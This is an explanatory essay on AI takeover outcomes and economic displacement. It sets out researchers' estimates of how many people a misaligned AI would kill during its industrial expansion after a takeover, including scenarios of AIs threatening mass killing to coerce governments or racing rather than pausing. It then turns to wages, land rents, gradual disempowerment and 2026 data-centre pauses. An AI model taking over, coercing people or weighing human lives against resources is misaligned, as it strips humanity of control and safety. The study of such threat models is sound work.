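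A rough calculation supports his figure for shelters. Suppose the economy has reached 6 PW and is growing at 0.48 a year. Giving everyone alive the 11 kW that a person in a rich country uses would take 90 TW, or 1.5% of the total. If the machines handed over a share f of everything they had built, replacing it at a growth rate g would take

t = −ln(1 − f) / g

With f = 0.015 and g = 0.48, that is about 12 days. This assumes that shelters need no more industry per watt than the rest of the economy, and that people enter them willingly.

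Boiling the oceans wouldn't save much time either. One contributor to an online discussion of the idea made a median guess that it would speed up expansion by several days, but thought a few months was also plausible. The gain is small because an AI able to release that much energy on Earth could soon build its industry in space. Even 220 PW of heat would take centuries to evaporate the oceans, which is too slow to save days or months. But that heat would at first warm the surface by something like 15°C a year, which people couldn't survive for long.

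### Why a delay costs so little

How much a month's delay would matter to an AI depends on what it could otherwise do with the time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has around 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

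Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than moving fast. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of millions of years would lose only a small part of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

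An ambitious AI would face the same choice in pursuing its own goals. While it waited, stars would burn fuel it could have used. The Sun shines for about 10 billion years in total, so each year of delay would waste about one ten-billionth of its light.

The AI would also lose the chance to reach some distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and beyond a certain distance nothing launched today could ever arrive, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord describes these limits in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The boundary is about 16.5 billion light years away, with some 20 billion galaxies inside it. Each year of waiting brings it about one light year closer, if distances are measured as they are today. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of space lost each year is about

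3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

which agrees with the figure of about one part in five billion that Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives. The table uses his rounded figure.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | A third of one |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 4 |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 20 |
| 31 years | 6 in 1 billion | About 120 |

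Greenblatt says that the AI would probably give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use if it spared people. By this calculation, his estimate would hold even if the delay were dozens of times longer than he expects. If the AI waited 31 years, the time Armstrong and Sandberg allow for taking Mercury apart, it would still lose only a few billionths. The size of the loss therefore depends much less on engineering than on whether the AI is patient enough to value a galaxy it won't reach for billions of years.

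### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks a very slight motive could be enough, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. He sees an 85% chance that an AI would have such a motive, and about a 15% chance that the motive would fail to protect people, after allowing for AIs that care a lot more. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He raises this slightly because the AI might not want to expand quickly, which leaves a chance of about 25% that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

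Redwood Research's notes combine this with two other causes of death. All the figures assume that misaligned AI has already taken over.

| Cause | Chance that a high fraction of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| AI that actively wants to kill or change people | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |
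| All causes together | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which almost everyone lives. Greenblatt counts some things as deaths that others might not, such as an AI rewriting someone's personality, or scanning someone's brain and running it on a computer against their wishes. Extinction means that everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover.

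These are one person's judgements, not based on experiments or the historical record. Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. During the discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people to about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. He attributed much of that change to uncertainty over what should count as extinction. He says the exact numbers shouldn't change what most people do about the risk, since a takeover would leave humanity powerless even if everyone survived.

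### When slight concern wouldn't be enough

An impatient AI could lose much more by sparing people. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, as many human investors do, it would count a month's delay as a loss of 0.4% of what it hoped to achieve. That is about 250 million times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for people could be too weak to save them if a month's delay meant losing much more than one millionth of what the AI hoped to achieve, which corresponds to a discount rate of only about 0.001% a year.

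He answers that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with people. This argument holds for an AI that cares mainly about the next few months. But if an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, a takeover would keep most of its value even if it took several years, so ordinary impatience could be enough to make the AI dangerous.

A race between AI systems would have a similar effect. Christiano thought it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A month's delay barely reduces the total that competing AIs can eventually have, but it can greatly reduce the share of one that waits while the others continue. In an economy growing at 0.48 a year, an AI that paused for a month would fall 4% behind a rival that didn't. If both could double every 16 days, it would fall behind by a factor of almost four. Each AI might prefer that people lived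 but still refuse to pause alone. They could agree to pause together, and very capable systems might be good at making such agreements, but they would need a way to check that none of them was cheating.

An AI with a small wish to keep people alive might also never act on it. Companies and governments are bad at looking after very low priorities, even when they cost little, partly because somebody has to spend time on each one. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might handle such priorities better, and considers it plausible but unlikely that they would neglect such a wish.

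Even an AI that acted on a wish to keep people alive might not save the Earth. Protecting the planet takes more resources than keeping people in shelters, and running people as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. An AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might therefore choose one of the options that use fewer resources. People could survive underground or in orbit, eating food made in factories, while the surface overheated and wild species died out. Greenblatt's survival figures include people in this position.

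Christiano gave other reasons why an AI that wasn't indifferent to people might still kill them. A weak AI might threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and carry out the threat. An AI might dislike people, or might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, in which case easily obtained resources elsewhere wouldn't help. He thought each of these scenarios was more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

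### Whether people would fight back

In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin objected to the idea that AI would kill billions of people as a side effect and leave the rest alive. In his view, people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die incidentally, he argued, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, which is probably harder, but too little to mind killing them afterwards.

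He therefore expects either few deaths or nearly complete extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Armies, hospitals and power grids can limit deaths for a while, but once they fail, people become far easier to kill. He also doubts that a rogue AI would make calm calculations about galaxies, because when today's systems defy people, they are often confused or acting out a malicious character.

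Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He says this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. The figure matches the result of treating the last two outcomes as the takeovers and counting half of people as killed in the middle one:

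(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 89%

On that reading, every takeover kills more than 1% of people, which leaves out the bloodless takeovers that Greenblatt thinks possible. So the 89% partly depends on an assumption about the question under debate.

The point about resistance is still a good one, because AI systems might have to start damaging the planet before they had effectively all power, which is how Greenblatt defines a takeover. Soares makes the related argument that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the first would be safer without them.

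Carl Shulman replied to Soares that an AI with advanced robots could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this wouldn't take many resources compared with feeding that person. If so, an AI whose power was secure wouldn't need to kill people to control them. A weaker AI might still kill a great many people early on, however much it valued distant galaxies.

### Whether AI would care even slightly

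Christiano compares the resources needed to spare humanity with what people already spend on other concerns. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places, honouring gods whose existence they doubt, and treating strangers well. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and can't think of a plausible kind of AI that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it.

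Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. People still keep some horses because they like them, but far fewer than before cars replaced them. An AI might also satisfy a faint liking for people with something it liked better, such as simpler, more cheerful imitations of them, much as someone who wants a pet without the trouble might buy a soft toy.

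Readers raised a different problem in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to both. A billionth of everything it could reach would be about 20 galaxies, with something like two trillion stars. But if it put each galaxy to the use it valued most, it might never give one to people.

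Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how much it could do with them. He thinks most people who met a weaker alien species would likewise leave it alone, even if they had a better use for its planet. He thinks ordinary commercial training has a reasonable chance of giving an AI a little of this respect for others. His critics find it strange to expect such a specific human habit in a mind that training has shaped so differently.

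But by his rough estimate, 60% of his optimism comes from trade rather than from the AI's own kindness. Aliens that the AI meets later might reward it for having kept people alive. It might also make an acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, without any incentive from trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive to do so at about 75%, assuming they took acausal trade seriously and no one else offered more for a different outcome.

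Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored scans of human brains, but he doesn't count that as survival. Another sceptic gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI would care even a little, and nearly all of that chance came from possible dealings with aliens. The sceptic gave only about a 1% chance that the AI would learn a suitable preference in training, because developers who got that close to success would probably have prevented the takeover.

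That last argument is too strong, because training that failed to make an AI obey people could still make it somewhat considerate towards them, just as a conqueror may spare civilians. But nobody can test whether any slight kindness in today's systems would survive in a superintelligence that could rewrite itself. If it didn't survive, the superintelligence would have no reason to let sunlight reach the Earth.

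## Could people be priced out of land and energy without a takeover?

People could lose land and energy to machines without any law being broken. Hans Moravec predicted this in his book *Robot* (1999). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the prediction to a wider audience in his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In the passage Joy quotes, robot industries compete for matter, energy and space in a completely free market and drive the price of all three "beyond human reach". People who can't afford what they need to live then die out.

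Moravec compares this to the meeting of North and South American mammals after the isthmus of Panama rose, when, he says, northern species wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials. The example is weaker than he suggests, because many of the pouched predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived. People can also own land, vote and collect taxes, which marsupials couldn't. Moravec thought taxes would give people some "breathing room", since a government could support everyone in style on the output of robots, perhaps for a long time. He still expected robots to replace people eventually.

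For Moravec to be right, the price of necessities would have to rise faster than people's incomes from all sources.

### A hectare of maize and a hectare of panels

Suppose a hectare of good American farmland grows 11 tonnes of maize a year, which sells for $170 a tonne. The farmer takes in about $1,900 and can afford perhaps $600 in rent after paying for seed, fertiliser, machinery and labour.

The same hectare, covered with solar panels laid out as Handmer describes, supplies 12 watts per square metre. That is 120 kW around the clock, or 1,051 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour ($80 per MWh), that electricity sells for $84,000. If equipment and upkeep take seven-eighths of the revenue, the solar company can pay up to $10,500 in rent. The table shows what happens as electricity gets cheaper, assuming equipment costs fall at the same rate.

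| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly revenue of a hectare of panels | Most the solar company can pay in rent |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $84,000 | $10,500 |
| $40 | $42,000 | $5,300 |
| $20 | $21,000 | $2,600 |
| $10 | $10,500 | $1,300 |
| $5 | $5,300 | $660 |
| $2 | $2,100 | $260 |

The farmer can outbid the solar company only when electricity costs less than about $4.60 per MWh, around a seventeenth of the starting price. If electricity got cheaper but panels and batteries didn't, the solar company would drop out much sooner, because a one-eighth fall in the electricity price would leave it no money for rent. Handmer's estimate that a data-centre developer could pay $100,000 an acre implies a similar rent, about $12,400 a hectare each year at 5% interest.

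But a developer who could pay $10,500 wouldn't have to while other land was available, whether on the next farm or in the desert. A rent of $600 adds only 57 cents to the cost of each MWh. Rents would approach $10,500 only once panels covered so much land that developers were bidding against each other for the rest.

Food would cost more by then. To match a rent of $10,500, the farmer would have to sell maize for about $1,070 a tonne, more than six times the present price. A person living on maize alone would need about 220 kg a year, which would cost about $240 at the farm gate instead of $38. Most people in rich countries could easily pay that. For someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line, the maize would take more than a fifth of their income instead of about 3%.

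Food factories might limit the increase in food prices. A factory that turned a fifth of its electricity into edible bacteria would use about $375 of electricity to feed one person for a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of the factory. So even if solar companies outbid every farmer for land, only people with very low incomes would be unable to afford food. Whether people would have incomes that low depends first on how machines affect wages.

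### Gains from trade and the cost of staying alive

Economists often answer fears like Moravec's with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky thinks it offers people little protection from superintelligence, but he illustrates it with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, workers can make ten hot dogs in six hours or 15 buns in four. In Sylvania, either job takes ten hours. Freedonia is faster at both, but it gives up 22.5 buns for every ten hot dogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs.

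Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Yudkowsky objects that this arithmetic assumes the workers survive whatever they earn. Suppose Sylvania has only 50 hours of labour, and its people need 40 hot dogs and 40 buns to survive. At the same exchange rate, trade raises what they can have from 30 of each to about 33, but they still starve.

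Horses are the standard example. The United States had around 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as ever, and people would have paid for the work, but usually less than the cost of hay and a stable, so owners stopped breeding them.

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that total spending on horses has gone up and down since cars arrived but has never approached zero, because people like riding and racing. Customers might likewise pay for human company in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services after machines could do everything else. But riding and racing support far fewer horses than farming and transport did.

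Growing food for people would also compete with powering machines for the same land. A hectare of maize can feed about 50 people on maize alone. A hectare of solar panels can run ten servers, which by Carlsmith's central estimate match 300 human brains, or the working hours of about 1,300 full-time employees. If servers were free, a landowner would earn more by feeding people only if each person's work were worth as much as that of 26 machine employees. But ten servers cost $4.25 million, so at prices close to today's, chips would limit the supply of machine labour long before land did.

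### Scarce computing

Noah Smith thinks this kind of shortage could protect people's wages. In a 2024 essay, he argued that even if AI became better than people at every job, its owners would use it for the most valuable work first. If an AI system could earn them $100 an hour designing drugs, they would earn less by having it do accounts for $30 an hour. A human accountant could therefore still charge $30, even though the AI would do the work better.

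How much protection this gives depends on why computing is scarce. Running one brain-equivalent on today's servers costs about $3,100 a year, or 35 cents an hour. If factories could keep making more chips at that cost, owners would add servers until the least valuable hour of machine work was worth little more than 35 cents, and the accountant couldn't charge $30 for long.

A lasting shortage of chips would keep wages up by limiting computing, without depriving people of anything they need to live. A shortage of land or energy would help people much less. It would also limit computing and might protect people's pay, but it would raise their rent and food bills. Smith's argument therefore needs a limit that applies to AI and not to people, and he accepted that competition for energy could defeat it.

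The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has put a similar idea into a formal model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the others. Wages settle at the value of the computing it would take to do the same work. In simplified form,

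Y = A(Q + cH) and w = Ac

where Y is output, Q is the amount of computing, H is the number of workers, c is the computing needed to match one worker, w is the wage and A is what a unit of computing produces. The wage stays at Ac however large Q gets, while labour's share of income, cH / (Q + cH), falls towards zero.

Six petawatts could run about 1,800 brain-equivalents for every person alive. If everyone worked full time, each person's hours would match about 0.23 of a brain-equivalent running continuously, so wages would make up about 1/8,000 of all income.

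Wages like these needn't mean poverty. If machine labour cost 35 cents an hour, most things machines made would be very cheap, so 35 cents would buy much more than it does now. In the model, average wages are higher than they were before AGI. Machines only add to what people can produce, so at worst, people could go on producing for each other as before.

That reassurance holds only if land is ignored. People can keep producing for each other only if they have somewhere to live and grow food, and machines that make everything else cheaper can't increase the supply of land.

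### When wages rise and when they fall

The outlook for wages gets worse when land is included. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in every kind of work. He accepts that two centuries of automation have raised wages, but thinks AGI could lower them. A vast number of machine workers would share a fixed amount of land with people, so each additional worker would produce less. Investors might also buy robots instead of the tools that make people productive.

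A simple calculation shows how much land matters. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for workers, tools and buildings keep pace, and landowners always receive a share s of income. Multiplying the number of workers by N then multiplies wages by

N^(−s)

The table uses the 1,800-fold increase that 6 PW could support, and assumes no improvement in technology.

| Land's share of income | Change in wages |
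|---|---|
| 5% | −31% |
| 20% | −78% |
| 50% | −98% |

A 31% cut would hurt most people but leave rich countries well above subsistence, and better technology could make up for it. A 98% cut would turn an American salary of $60,000 into about $1,400 a year. Land would also cost more, and so food and housing probably would too.

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources together earn less than 5% of income today, and their share isn't noticeably rising. But today's economy uses very little of the available sunlight. If production requires land and other inputs can't easily replace it, landowners' share of income will grow as machines multiply, and could eventually approach 100%.

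They also find that, with no shortage of land, wages rise quickly as long as machines differ even slightly from people, because plentiful machines raise the value of whatever people do relatively well. Immigrants can raise local workers' wages in the same way when their skills differ. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate unless technology also makes people more productive.

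With a fixed supply of land that earns a constant share s of income, and technology that improves only machines, their condition for rising wages amounts to

ε < 1/s

where ε is the elasticity of substitution, here between machines and people. If land earns 5% of income, wages keep rising unless ε reaches 20, which would make machines and people almost interchangeable. If land earns 50%, an ε above 2 is enough to push wages down. Most estimates put ε at 1 or less today, but those estimates come from machines that still need people to run them.

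Even with unlimited land, the switch from tools to robots that Barnett describes could lower wages. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, some businesses use only robots and others combine workers with equipment. If a third of income in the businesses that employ people goes to equipment, wages fall unless the productivity of human work grows at least half as fast as that of robots.

Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. They describe a study by Korinek and a colleague in which wages rise while automation is partial, then fall and stagnate as it nears completion. If that is right, a decade of rising wages would be weak evidence that wages would stay high once machines could do the last few jobs.

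In these models, Moravec's squeeze comes late. While solar panels cover only a few per cent of the land, land is cheap and plentiful, and the main threat to wages is competition from machine workers. As panels spread over the continents, landowners receive a growing share of the world's income.

### Who would own the machines and the land

A farmer who owned the land could get rich this way, but a tenant could lose their livelihood. Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families, largely because sheep farmers paid more rent. The law allowed this, and total income from the land rose.

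How people would live therefore depends only partly on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to end up much better off because they have other income, such as returns on investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with the models. An economy that produces hundreds of times as much as today's could keep everyone in luxury if everyone had a claim on even a small part of the output.

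Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think most people would have very small claims. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because equipment such as hammers loses value when there aren't enough workers to use it. As the rich accumulated more equipment, returns on it fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove that correction.

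Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and appears to be well over 0.9 for share ownership. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. In Trammell and Patel's illustration, if nearly all income came from capital, the Gini for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

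People with a little wealth mostly hold it in their homes, which produce nothing an automated economy needs. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If competition among developers raised the price of that pasture to Handmer's $100,000 an acre, it would be worth more than $40 million. The house might lose value, since part of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs.

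People in poor countries would be in an even weaker position. Those countries have been catching up with rich ones mainly by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, and cheap labour would no longer be an advantage. Many of them also don't fully own their natural resources. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example. A family in such a country might have no wages, no shares and a government with no AI companies to tax.

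Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, argues that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. He thinks labour's share of income could fall a long way, but would reach zero only if people became worthless in every task or capital kept growing faster than everything else forever. For capital to keep growing that way, returns on new machines would have to stay high enough to attract savings no matter how many machines already existed. A shortage of land would eventually reduce those returns. Rapid progress would also make machines obsolete sooner, so they would have to earn more each year to be worth buying. If a server loses 20% of its value each year and savers want a 4% return, it has to earn 24% a year.

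Albrecht may be right about labour's share of income, but that share is a poor guide to whether people can afford to live. If it fell from 60% to 5% while the economy grew a hundredfold, total wages would be about eight times what they are now. If it stayed at 30% but rents rose faster than pay, many people would be worse off.

### Whether the claims would hold

Shares and title deeds have value only while courts and police enforce them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel. He grants that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, which include people remaining the main owners of capital and property rights lasting indefinitely. He sees no reason to expect either in a world where AI does all the work and makes all the investments.

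If AI systems could own property, he argues, the ones told to seek the highest returns would end up with most of it. If they couldn't, they would struggle to do business. If AI systems held most of the wealth while people had little power, the systems might cooperate to take what people still owned while continuing to respect one another's property. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with the Europeans who reached the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people living there but didn't necessarily value those people's labour more than the land.

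Investors, however, have reason to protect the legal system that protects them, and a government that cancels one group's property frightens everyone else who owns something. Companies run by AI would need enforceable contracts at least as much as companies do now. But needing contracts gives a company reason to protect the property of those it deals with, which might not include people who neither work nor invest much. Many governments have taken land from people with little political power without losing their banks' trust.

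Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality itself than Trammell and Patel. If he could live safely with a thousand times his current wealth, he wouldn't mind someone else owning a galaxy. He also thinks a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable, provided people stayed in control and could collect it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Governments and companies treat people well partly because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, much of the pressure to look after people disappears.

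AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Moravec predicted. He counted on governments to tax the robots and support everyone else, at least for a while. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from AI companies might be reluctant to do that.

Suppose a government is deciding whether a solar company may take over a farming district. If it taxes revenue at 10%, it collects $190 a year from a hectare of maize and $8,400 from a hectare of panels. Today, the government would also have to consider the farmers' votes, the jobs that depend on the farmers and the trouble they could cause by blocking roads. If robots did the policing and the farming, it would have to worry only about the votes, and the company could spend far more than the farmers on winning voters over.

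Losses of this kind could reinforce each other. Companies with more money can influence laws and the media, and new laws and attitudes can bring them more money. This could happen without anyone planning it, as in Critch's story of automated companies that end up trading mainly with each other. A country that held back to protect its citizens might also lose business to one that didn't.

Some countries already live mostly on income their citizens don't produce. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims most of their citizens live in abject poverty because rulers have no incentive to look after them. This is true of many Venezuelans but not of most Saudis or Omanis, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and free health care. The main thing Saudis and Omanis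 lack is the power to remove their rulers.

The Gulf states therefore suggest that people can live comfortably without being economically necessary, but only as long as whoever controls the revenue allows it. Gulf rulers still need loyal soldiers and have reason to fear unrest, while a ruler with an obedient robot army might have neither constraint. Norway is a more encouraging example. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters still decide what to do with the money.

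Pensioners are another reason to doubt that governments look after only the people they need. Governments don't need them as workers or soldiers, yet many rich countries spend more on them than on any other group. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most younger people expect to be old one day. But current workers pay for those pensions and could in principle refuse. In a fully automated economy, nobody who received public money could put pressure on the state in that way.

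### What leverage people would have left

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive without workers, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may put dangerous weapons within reach of many more people, and a society might find a safe way to distribute enough power for everyone to have a say in its laws. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work disappears. They don't describe how such a system would work, and it would have to give people enough power to be taken seriously but not enough for any one of them to start an epidemic.

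Kulveit responds, and Mowshowitz agrees, that people's share of useful military power would shrink along with their share of capital. Their threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state as well. This is plausible if AI systems can defend against anything people might do. But biological weapons are harder to defend against than rifles, so either side could have the advantage for some time.

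In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, people lose jobs, influence and land without serious opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history. He expects political movements, counter-movements and open conflict, with countries taking different paths.

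Jedlička also thinks that widespread fear of losing land and work to AI could cause an upheaval years before AI was capable of taking either. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity". Similarly, even a bank with sound finances fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

Data centres now use 0.3% of humanity's energy, and local opposition and moratoriums are already delaying some of them. This supports Jedlička's claim that people wouldn't simply watch, but it doesn't show that they would win, nor does he claim so. Handloom weavers in early nineteenth-century England rioted and petitioned Parliament but still lost their trade.

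Timing would probably matter more than how strongly people felt. Today, power-station workers can stop a data centre by going on strike, and a government that loses their taxes or votes notices quickly. They could use that leverage to secure shares, land or legal rights, but only while the power station cannot run without them.

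## What laws and institutions could keep room for people?

American voters have already begun to use their leverage. In 2026, New York, Texas and dozens of towns restricted new data centres, mostly because residents objected to higher power bills, water use, noise and pollution from gas generators. Texas matters most because developers plan to build about a quarter of new American capacity there, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026).

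### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts connection requests at more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that, which would be more than three times the capacity of all the data centres in the world.

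Each project had to disclose its subsidies, owners, expected electricity and water use, and plans to protect its neighbours. ERCOT immediately postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

The order didn't affect data centres that were already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. TechSpot reported that it also exempted projects that supplied all their own power. Abbott partly closed this gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. A gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid.

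The permit pause worked badly. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. An automated filing system had kept approving construction permits, so the regulator suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications. According to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*, the Houston Chronicle reviewed 14 projects and found that construction had progressed on at least six. The operators said they had complied with the regulator's orders, and some said the regulator had allowed them to continue.

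Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause after the vote. Ten days later, his office told the regulator to resume, almost a month before the audit was due. One of the first approvals was for a 750 MW gas plant to serve a data centre that SpaceX wants to build at Starbase, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

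The pause on grid connections seems to have lasted longer, since The National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. But it delayed much less than 474 GW of building. When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it put only 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from the study.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections. Laws it passes in the spring would generally not take effect until September.

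### Limits in other places

New York acted three weeks before Texas. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July pauses state environmental permits for new data centres able to use 50 MW or more. It exempts centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and doesn't cover local permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date.

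On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans and twelve partial ones among them. Many of the measures cap power, typically at 25 MW. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

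Other countries have used planning and grid rules for longer. The Netherlands allows very large data centres in only a few places. Ireland's energy regulator decided in 2025 that new data centres must provide generators or batteries able to match their demand.

### Whether developers move or make their own power

Developers were planning to generate their own power months before Texas closed its grid to them. In March 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power at data centres worldwide, compared with 2 GW in operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Only about 7.5 GW was under construction. Michael Thomas, who runs the research company Cleanview, found 59 American data centres planning about 90 GW of their own power, more than a quarter of all planned capacity. In *Bypassing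 the Grid*, he attributes this to longer and longer waits to connect to the grid.

A pause makes that wait longer. Latitude Media's *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas* argues that the state was quietly encouraging companies to build off the grid. Mondaq's legal commentary *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers in a hurry to consider options that don't involve ERCOT. So a limit on grid connections may protect other customers' electricity supply but do little to limit land use or pollution.

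There is less evidence of American developers moving elsewhere because of the pauses. The best example of a pause moving construction elsewhere is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Much of the building moved to Johor in Malaysia, which had hardly any data centres before and became one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. Elon Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by saying that data centres in space looked attractive, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

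### Limits on land and heat

These rules deal with buildings that use tens or hundreds of megawatts. In an economy that uses petawatts, governments could keep room for people by capping the share of land that solar farms and data centres may cover, and reserving the rest for homes, farms and wild species.

A cap could be strict without making anyone poor. If solar farms of the kind Handmer describes covered 5% of the world's land, they would supply about 89 TW, enough to give everyone alive the 11 kW that a person in a rich country uses. Nearly all of what the cap prevented would be computing beyond that level.

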